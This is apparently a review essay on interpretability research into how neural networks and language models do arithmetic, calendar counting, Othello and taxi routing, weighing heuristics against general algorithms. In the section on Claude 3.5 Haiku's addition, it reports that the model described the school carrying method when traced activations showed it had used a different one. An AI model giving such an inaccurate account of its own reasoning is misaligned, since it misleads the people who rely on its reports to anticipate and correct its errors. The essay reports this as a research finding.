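Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories themselves, so the model's own abstractions may differ. They also warn that their models store numbers such as 226 as single tokens, while the methods people use depend on separating the digits. A model that takes each digit as a separate token might work differently.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more order than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests, even in models that read each number as a single token. They identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, they recorded the activations of the units group while Llama 3 8B computed 261 + 512 = 773, then inserted them while it computed 347 + 231. The answer changed from 578 to 573. Over 200 pairs of sums, such swaps changed only the intended digit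 in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. They found similar groups in Gemma 2 9B, which reads numbers digit by digit.

These results partly describe the same neurons at a different level. A neuron that responds to a 5 in the tens place is a pattern heuristic in one study and could belong to the tens group in the other. The main experiments of Baeumel and colleagues also left out sums with carrying, although they report that such sums use the same mechanisms. Handling columns separately is only part of the school method. Other work on Llama models points to a shared base-10 addition mechanism.

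Models also use many of the same heuristics across notations. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems in symbols, Python code and words. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of multiplications written as symbols and 96.9% of those written as code, yet many of the most important neurons were the same. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model has the right neurons but activates them wrongly. However, the copied activations come from layers where the answer is already forming, so copying them may have supplied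 the answer instead of repairing the calculation.

### Evidence from other tasks

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained two models to multiply numbers of three to five digits and measured accuracy at each position in the answer. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 10% in the middle, no better than guessing.

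They explain this by the number of input digits a shortcut needs. The last digit of 48 × 39 requires only the 8 and the 9, because 8 × 9 = 72 and everything else adds a multiple of ten. The first digit is nearly as easy. If the numbers begin with 9 and 4, as in 93 × 47, the product lies between 90 × 40 = 3,600 and 99 × 49 = 4,851, so it must start with 3 or 4. But the tens digit of 48 × 39 depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the 7 carried from 72, which add up to 67 and give the 7 in 1,872.

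Deng and colleagues define the quality of a shortcut as the share of problems in which the digits it uses give the right output digit when all others are set to zero. They found that models were most accurate at positions where good shortcuts needed few digits. They conclude that models learn a series of shortcuts, starting with the simplest, and never learn the multiplication algorithm. The pattern fits that account, but the middle digits also take the most steps in the school method, so a model that had partly learned the algorithm could make similar errors. Accuracy by position alone can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers would also need to examine the model's internals.

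Researchers can read the state of the board from the activations of the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found the same in seven other language models trained on the game. A network could compute the board state by a general procedure or by many local rules, and *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) presents evidence for local rules. For example, when a player moves to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank, the network shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a mistake if B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and later layers have to correct it.

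The researchers also found neurons that detect the board patterns that make a move legal. Of the 1,036 such patterns in Othello, 75.2% had a neuron that detected them almost perfectly. The network's top choice is illegal only about 0.01% of the time, but a simple program for the game would never choose an illegal move.

They could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm, though it may have little room for one, because it has only eight layers and replaying a game move by move can take 60 successive steps. Commenters on the post added that many parallel checks can implement an algorithm if a short description generates them all. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later project, describes rules that share a form. Each rule tests whether a given number of pieces would flip in a given direction before a given square.

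Models can also learn heuristics that are irrelevant to the task, unlike those in arithmetic and Othello. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. The model classified 77% of ordinary test reviews correctly, but its accuracy dropped by 33 percentage points when the researchers inserted the name associated with the wrong label. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

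Patching showed how the names had this effect. Early MLPs add information about the actor at the name, and a few attention heads in late layers read it and push the output towards a label, regardless of the rest of the review. Switching off those heads cut the loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6. The results show how few examples a model can need to pick up such a shortcut, but not how often this happens with ordinary data, because Eshuijs and colleagues created the correlation.

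### Errors that depend on how likely the answer is

An older argument started from the training task instead of the network's parts. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict likely text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task. They asked GPT-4 to decode a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, a version that is common online. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. With a shift of 12, which is much rarer, GPT-4 decoded the encoded form of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

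Training for reasoning reduced these effects. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, although a gap reappeared on some harder ones. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Much stronger models have since replaced both systems, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform.

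A model that makes such errors may still have a general procedure. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise while the model generates text, in which case it could distort the output of a sound procedure.

### What errors to expect on new inputs

If a model relies mainly on one heuristic, anyone who knows that heuristic can predict the model's errors. The film-review classifier, for example, will tend to misjudge a favourable review that names an actor it associates with unfavourable ones. Errors are much harder to predict when an answer depends on hundreds of small contributions.

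A pupil who forgets to borrow will probably get both 226 − 68 and 227 − 68 wrong, and a teacher who knows this can predict the next mistake. In a model that works as Nikankin and colleagues describe, changing 226 to 227 makes neurons that respond to an even first number less active and other neurons more active. The model gets 227 − 68 right only if the neurons' combined support for 159 is greater than for any other number. It could therefore solve one problem and fail the other, even though the same rules of arithmetic apply to both. Counting the heuristics that apply to each problem would not help predict failure, since the problems that models got wrong in the study had more of them than those they got right.

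The view also predicts that some answers will be partly right. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help when the result is 4,000, but one that tracks the last digit may still work, so the model could get the last digit right and the size of the number wrong. Many fallible rules may still be reliable together over a familiar range, as the Othello network's low error rate suggests. But a user could not tell from a list of the rules where that range ends. The user would have to add up the rules' contributions for each new input, which takes about as much work as running the model.

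## The view that training can produce general algorithms

Researchers have analyzed the workings of a few small trained networks almost completely and found that they contain a general algorithm. They have also found related procedures in language models, including two of the models in which Nikankin and colleagues reported a "bag of heuristics". Supporting these claims requires testing the steps between input and answer.

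### What it means to implement an algorithm

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains such a test with a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first computes *S = x + y*, stores the result at some location *L*, and then adds *z*. On the input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm returns 6. Replacing *S* with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), changes the algorithm's output to 9 + 3 = 12. The researchers then run the network on (1, 2, 3), replace the activations at *L* with those from (4, 5, 6), and check whether it also returns 12. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which a proposed algorithm determines the expected output in advance.

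One swap is weak evidence. A network that began by adding the last two digits would also return 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Taking the replacement from (4, 5, 0) instead separates the two hypotheses, since the first still gives 12 and the second gives 1 + 5 = 6. With three digits there are 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs to try. For an original input *o* and a second input *c* that supplies the replacement, the test is whether

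*N(o, with L taken from c) = A(o, with S taken from c)*

where *N* is the network's output and *A* is the algorithm's. If this holds for every pair, and for each of the algorithm's variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Real networks seldom pass perfectly, so researchers report the share of pairs that pass, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

A hypothesis's high accuracy doesn't show whether a network performs steps that the hypothesis leaves out. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compared several hypotheses about a small GPT-2 model trained to add three numbers. The hypothesis that the model adds all three at once scored perfectly at every layer, but it includes no intermediate sums, so its score doesn't show whether the model computes any.

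Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tried the method on a harder task, working out how two sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not" are logically related. The training set contained only the examples that a simple symbolic program would need to solve the rest. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the test questions right, and an older type of network got 46%. Using interchange interventions, the researchers found that the BERT network partly followed an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase, but they found no sign of this algorithm in the older network.

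Networks rarely store a variable in its own set of neurons. In a 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of items are alike. No group of neurons behaved like the variable "the first pair matches". Researchers found the variable only after rotating the coordinates, so that each new axis was a weighted mix of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, which optimises such axes until swapping values along them between inputs has the effects that the algorithm predicts. This search is flexible enough that it can find an alignment that holds only for the inputs it used, which limits how much the result proves.

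### Addition on a clock

The best-understood algorithm learned by a neural network performs modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each number from 0 to 112 was a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network answered nearly all the others correctly.

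Inside the network, each number has a position on several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 360° × *k* / 113. The network holds the two coordinates of that point, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which together make a Fourier feature. To add two numbers it has to add their angles, but it has only the coordinates. Two school identities give the coordinates of the sum:

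*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

*sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)*

The attention heads and the MLP compute these products approximately. The output layer then compares the result with the position of every candidate answer *c*, using a third identity:

*cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)*

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The final score of *c* is a weighted sum of these cosines over the network's frequencies.

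A clock with 12 numbers shows why using more than one frequency helps. With frequency 1, each number is 30° further round than the last, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. Those are the coordinates of 60°, the position of 2. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 are only 30° away and score 0.87, so a little noise could change the answer. With frequency 5, each step is 150°, which puts neighbours almost opposite each other. The table adds the two scores with equal weights.

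| Candidate for 8 + 6 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now scores 2 and the nearest rivals score 1. Modulo 113, the right answer is harder to separate from its neighbours, because with frequency 1 alone it would score 1 and each neighbour would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these give the right answer a score of 5 and each of its neighbours about −2.

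Three checks support this account. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million logits (one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer). When the researchers removed all other frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%, so the removed frequencies had only been adding noise. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five cosines and sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

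This procedure passes the working tests for a general algorithm within its range. It applies the same steps to all 12,769 pairs and uses a handful of frequencies instead of a table with an entry for each pair. But it generalises only to new pairs of numbers the network saw in training. The procedure is undefined for 113 because the network has no input symbol for it, even though 113 is one full turn of the circle and so equivalent to 0. The network also has to learn the angles from training. If the researchers had left out every pair containing 57, the network would not have learned which angle to give 57 as an input, and a perfect method of adding angles would not have helped.

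### From memorising to calculating

The network did not start with this algorithm. It soon got all its training examples right but still failed on other pairs, as a lookup table would. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

To see what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at different points in training with only the five frequencies it ended up using, and how well it did without them. They distinguish three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training answers without using the five frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, its training answers increasingly depended on those frequencies, although its accuracy on new pairs barely changed. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy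 on new pairs rose sharply. During the middle phase, anyone looking only at test scores would have concluded that the network had learned nothing general.

The networks came to use the circular algorithm because of weight decay, which constantly pulls parameters towards zero during training. Once a network has memorised its examples, the loss does little to change it. But the circular algorithm gets the same answers with smaller parameters, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. With enough training data there was no delay, and accuracy on old and new pairs improved together. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes the process in terms of a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and hypothesises that no other kind of circuit matters for the loss in modular addition.

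This result weakens one argument for expecting networks to learn heuristics, which is that training cannot reinforce a partly built algorithm. In this network, training kept building one for thousands of epochs before test scores improved. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the task had one exact rule with no exceptions and few enough inputs for the network to see each training pair thousands of times.

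### Different algorithms with the same score

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks to add modulo 59. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock, and found that some networks use a different one, which they call the Pizza. A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock.

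The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The points for 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so the halfway point is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The same is true of 9 and 3, although the first pair adds up to 10 and the second to 0. In the formula, every score gets an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

*score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))*

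For 8 and 6 at frequency 1, the factor is 0.87. For 8 and 2 it is 0, so every candidate answer scores the same. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. A Pizza network left with only one circle answered 32.8% of sums correctly, compared with 91.4% with three circles and 100% when intact. A Clock network with three circles still scored 100%.

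Which algorithm appeared depended on the architecture, such as the width of the network and how much it could use attention. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes easy, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which MLPs compute easily. Only a minority of the networks learned either algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, 34% placed the numbers on clean circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions for later study. The experiments therefore show that training can produce an algorithm that people understand, but not that it usually does.

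How different the algorithms are depends on how abstractly they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method of identifying a number from its remainders. If so, the networks share a strategy but differ in their detailed steps. The more detailed description is more useful for predicting errors, because only it shows that a Pizza circle works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

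A researcher can also mistake a simple algorithm for a disorderly collection of rules by analyzing it in the wrong coordinates. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a one-layer transformer turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 3² = 2, 3³ = 6 and 3⁵ = 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵ = 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the numbers are ordered by exponent instead of size, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clear groups.

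### Circles in language models

Modular addition networks are trained only on that task, whereas a language model has to learn arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

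They propose that the models represent a number *a* by its size together with its position on four circles:

*h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100*

Here *C* is a matrix that places these nine values in the residual stream, and the angles are in radians. The period *T* is the distance between numbers that share a position. On the circle with period 10, 7 and 17 share a position, so the position gives the units digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. For 17 + 25, the circle with period 10 gives 2, the units digit of 7 + 5, and the circle with period 100 gives 42.

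To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in information about the right one. Patching in the model's own full state raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Patching in only what the nine-value helix captures raised it by 7.21. The nine most informative directions that a standard statistical method found raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect.

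In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. All three models have a helix for the sum at the last token, but Kantamneni and Tegmark traced individual components only in GPT-J. The helix does not capture everything the models use. On three of the five other tasks they tried, including multiplying by 1.5, it did worse than the statistical baseline. GPT-J's representation also changes abruptly at 100, so a helix fitted to two-digit numbers may not describe how it handles larger ones.

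Nikankin and colleagues also studied two of these models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the two accounts partly describe the same thing. A neuron that fires when the result is divisible by 5 looks like a heuristic by itself. Together with neurons for the other remainders, it helps mark a position on a circle with period 5, and the group works the same way for every number. The accounts still differ in what they imply for untested sums, which a complete set of circles should handle but a bag of heuristics may happen to cover badly. GPT-J gets nearly a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, which suggests that if it runs the Clock algorithm, its version is imprecise.

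### One adder for sums, months, weekdays and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" with the shared adder mentioned earlier, which works in base 10. The adder computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The model uses this method even though language models also arrange the months in a circle, with December next to January, which suggests that they might instead move six places round the circle, as the small networks do.

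The model had to count forward from a given month, weekday or hour on a 24-hour clock. When the count was at most one full cycle, such as 12 months, it got 82% of the months, 92% of the weekdays and 97% of the hours right. Over two full cycles, the figures were 65%, 71% and 71%.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to locate the calculation. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months separately. Taking "October" from one question and putting it into "two months after April" made the model answer "December". After that MLP, they could no longer cleanly separate the two inputs, but they could swap the answer. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Just after the layer 18 MLP, the researchers could not find a circle of months for the answer. The circle appeared only several layers later.

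The strongest evidence comes from patching between tasks. When the researchers took the relevant part of the state from "6 + 8 =" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Conversely, the state from "six months after August" made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14. A representation of the months as a twelve-point circle could not have produced this result, because 14 and 2 are the same point on that circle. States from questions whose answer was March likewise produced 3 or 15, depending on the sum behind them. Patches from month questions into sums gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting those where the model's answer was 100 too high, such as 114, and never produced the name of a month.

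Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on its own circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups with periods 5 and 10 both point to 2, the correct position for 22. Switching off the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from even answers to neighbouring odd ones, or the reverse.

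The table gives the model's accuracy with the 28 neurons switched off, and with all the other neurons in that MLP switched off instead. The calendar questions here cover one cycle. The normal scores differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate set of runs.

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
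| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The account is least complete for weekdays. When the researchers moved states from weekday questions into sums, the results were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. They are confident that the model uses the same neurons for weekdays, but do not claim to understand how it numbers the days.

Most of the model's errors arise when it has to convert a sum to a month. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was above 12. For example, it got "Twenty months after October" wrong, where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. Yet when the researchers patched states from such wrongly answered questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of the interventions, so it had often added correctly and made its mistake in a later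 step.

When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24, it did badly, even with sums no larger than those in the calendar questions. Its ability to turn 14 into February does not give it a general procedure for finding remainders.

### What a shared adder allows one to predict

If two tasks rely on the same neurons, a change to those neurons should affect both. This prediction held for wordings the researchers had not used to find the neurons. When they rephrased the weekday question as "Today is Monday. In three days, what day will it be?", the model answered 95% of such questions correctly, but switching off the 28 neurons reduced this to 50%. By the same reasoning, a fault in the group with period 5 should cause related errors in sums, months and hours.

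Knowing the mechanism also helps to predict where errors will occur. If the model adds first and converts the sum to a month afterwards, four months after November should be harder than four months after January, because the sum goes past December and needs an extra step. The November question would be no harder if the model moved round a circle of months. The model is less accurate on questions that need the extra step.

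But a shared adder does not guarantee a correct answer, because the model must also give the adder the right numbers and use its result correctly. Geiger and colleagues point out that an algorithm helps to predict behaviour on new inputs only if the system maps those inputs to the right variables. Small changes of wording can apparently disrupt some part of this process in Llama-3.1-8B. When Feucht and colleagues reworded the months question to ask when a pregnant woman would give birth, accuracy fell from 81% to 19%, although the arithmetic was the same and the adder was still in the network. They did not establish which step failed.

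Reuse on four tasks also doesn't show that the model will use the adder on a fifth. The study covered one model and only questions that move forward in time. "What month is four months before July?" requires computing 7 − 4, which the model might do with the same neurons, different neurons or a memorised list. Finding out which would take another round of patching.

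## The view that reliable and unreliable mechanisms work side by side

When Llama-3.1-8B named the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum and made its mistake in a later step. Such a network can contain both reliable and unreliable mechanisms, and either kind may determine a given answer, so neither "a bag of heuristics" nor "a general algorithm" fully describes it. Queloz and Beckmann base their account of machine understanding on this possibility, which they call polyphony. A polyphonic model's answers come from several mechanisms of uneven reliability, which may complement, duplicate or override one another.

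Queloz and Beckmann argue that it is unsafe to assume that a language model that can explain a task can also do it and spot mistakes in it. People usually assume this about each other. A pupil who can explain how to add can probably also add and spot mistakes in someone else's sums, because the same knowledge supports all three abilities. In one of Queloz and Beckmann's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme, but then completed such a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

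### Two rough methods and one exact answer

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Queloz and Beckmann, one path through the network uses stored associations between sums and answers to estimate a total near 92. Another path uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together the two paths can produce 95, which neither can produce alone.

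Suppose the correct answer is 95 and the model picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. The candidates 85, 95 and 105 are ten apart, so it picks 95 whenever the estimate is between 90 and 100. An estimate of 92 still leads to the right answer, while an estimate of 89 leads to 85. Combining the final digit with the estimate therefore always gives the right answer if the digit is correct and the estimate is off by less than 5.

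When asked how it added two numbers to get 95, Claude described the school method of carrying. The researchers found that it had used a different method, so its explanation would mislead anyone trying to predict where it will make errors.

Queloz and Beckmann use this case to argue against a common inference among researchers, that an answer doesn't come from a sound mechanism if it depends partly on a heuristic that would be unreliable on its own. By "sound" they mean, roughly, that the mechanism's internal states correspond to the things that matter for the task, and that it would give correct answers across a stated range of cases if it ran and controlled the output.

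The arithmetic above shows that the inference is invalid, but not that Claude's method is sound for all two-digit sums. For that, the estimate would have to stay within 5 of the truth for all 8,100 pairs, and tracing one sum can't establish this. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied also combined ranges with remainders, and they sometimes failed because the combined support for the right answer was too weak. After finding a heuristic, researchers still have to test the whole combination to learn whether it is reliable.

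### When a known circuit is idle

Queloz and Beckmann also reject the inference that if a sound circuit for a task is inactive on some inputs, no sound mechanism produces the answers to those inputs. This inference assumes that the network has only one sound circuit for the task.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* tested that assumption by having GPT-2 complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. They searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each got every example right. Over twenty searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

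These results show that many circuits can do the task in isolation. The evidence that one takes over when another is idle is weaker. When the researchers removed the first circuit, the rest of the model scored 46.2%, about as well as guessing between the two names, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. A circuit that works in isolation can evidently fail when the rest of the network is running.

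The study also found that three connections, which form a chain from the input to the output, reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves. Cutting any one of these connections in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. The model can therefore compensate for the loss of one connection, but only by relying on the other two.

Better evidence exists that one part of a model can replace another. Queloz and Beckmann cite work showing that when experimenters disable an attention head that copies the right name, backup heads in later layers compensate. So an inactive circuit doesn't prove that an answer is unsound. But if nobody has checked any other circuit, there is no longer a reason to trust the answer, and anyone monitoring the circuit should treat the mechanism behind the answer as unknown.

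### Four conditions for trust

Queloz and Beckmann replace the two inferences with four conditions. A sound mechanism must be present in the network, the input must activate it, it must be applied correctly to the case, and its result must control the output. Llama's shared adder could in principle fail any of the last three. An unusual wording might not activate it, an earlier layer might give it 7 instead of 8 for August, or it might compute 14 correctly while a stronger association with another month determined the answer. A model may also be unable to do enough computation when it has to answer immediately, and writing out intermediate steps can then help.

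They also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the mechanism is, and hold is how reliably the mechanism is applied correctly and controls the output. A poor mechanism that always runs and a good one that often fails to control the output can produce equally uneven test scores.

Experiments can check some of these conditions for a single answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked what else to check. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy disorder preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal features for preeclampsia, it instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis. The preeclampsia diagnosis was therefore present in the model and affected its output, at least for this patient.

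### A good map and illegal turns

In the most detailed case, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch to predict taxi routes through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW", and the network had to predict the next turn. The most accurate version, trained on rides that wandered at random, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But when the researchers drew the map that its rides implied, some streets ran in impossible directions and others jumped over the streets in between. They concluded that the network had not come close to recovering the real map.

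In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked for the map in the network's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations recorded there and subtracted the overall average, which gave 4,516 directions in the residual stream. They read the taxi's position on new rides by finding the closest direction. For 99.6% of intersections, this reading was right at least 90% of the time. They also trained a probe for each of the eight possible moves to predict where that move would lead. At intersections excluded from the probes' training, the predictions were right for 89.2% of legal moves.

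To check that the network uses this information, the researchers also changed its activations when a taxi was one move from its destination. The edit placed the taxi at a different intersection, also one move away but requiring a different turn. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 tests. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of tests when the researchers inserted random intersections.

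Reaching a destination requires knowing its direction as well as the streets, and the network has a separate mechanism that tracks this direction. Removing this mechanism reduced the success rate for the most distant destinations from 94% to 23%, while more than 99% of moves remained legal.

#### Why the network still went wrong

The illegal turns come largely from superposition. The residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another. The network stores 4,516 intersections, and most of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions. Their directions therefore overlap, with an average angle of 48.1° between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's.

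Suppose the network records the taxi's true position with strength *w*. An intersection whose direction lies at an angle *θ* to the true one then also registers a signal of *w* cos *θ*. The wrong intersection becomes the more active of the two if noise favours it by more than

*w*(1 − cos *θ*)

At 48.1° the cosine is about 0.67, so the margin is about a third of the strength, *w*. The researchers restored weak signals to a strength of 509, which gives a margin of about 169. In one common type of failure, the median strength was 244, which gives a margin of 81. Noise along a single direction is typically about 50, even when the network represents the position correctly. Because there are thousands of rival intersections, some will receive much more noise than that.

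Many of these mistakes do no harm, because the network tends to represent intersections similarly when they have the same legal moves. If it confuses two places where the taxi can go north or east, its next turn will be legal at both. It can then recover, because it works out its position partly from the positions it recorded earlier in the ride.

The position signal is weakest in situations that training almost never included. Training rides started a median of 9 moves from their destination, whereas the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map, which Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test, started 32 moves away. The network made an illegal move on 8.5% of stress-test rides. Positions where the taxi was at least 60 moves into its ride and still at least 20 from its destination made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the stress test, where they accounted for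 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal move.

In a second test, the experimenters overrode the network's choice three quarters of the time and forced the legal move it gave the lowest probability. The network made an illegal move on 25.6% of these detour rides. Repeated forcing took the taxi far from its goal along improbable routes, where the position signal is weak, but a single forced move did not weaken the signal more than a move the network chose.

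Overlap does not explain every failure. In 29% of the illegal moves in the stress test, the position signal had become so weak that the strongest wrong intersection barely overlapped with the right one. In another 16%, the network had also activated a signal for giving up the ride.

#### What the repairs confirm

If noise in the position signal causes the illegal moves, removing the noise should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues removed the noise just before illegal moves in the stress test, which cut the probability of such moves by 80% in one type of failure and 90% in another. They also reinforced the correct position after every move, which raised the share of stress rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3% and the share of detour rides that reached their goal from 63.1% to 71.9%.

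This is good evidence that the network could use its map when it had a clear position. The method is less useful as a remedy, because the experimenters worked out the taxi's true position themselves and supplied it. Even with a clearer position, more than a quarter of detour rides still failed.

The result also depends on how the network was trained. The table compares networks trained on shortest routes, on shortest routes with some noise, and on random rides. An intersection counts as readable if the method above identified it at least 90% of the time.

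| Training rides | Readable intersections | Stress rides with no illegal move | Detour rides that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with noise | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random, large network | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random, small network | 99.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% |

The pessimistic conclusion may well be right for the first two networks. But the low figures don't prove that a map is absent, since a different kind of probe read the taxi's position from the first network with 92.3% accuracy. Probes can read the position about equally well from the two networks trained on random rides, but the small one lost track of it about a third as often during stress rides. This may be partly because the small network trained for six passes through the data instead of one.

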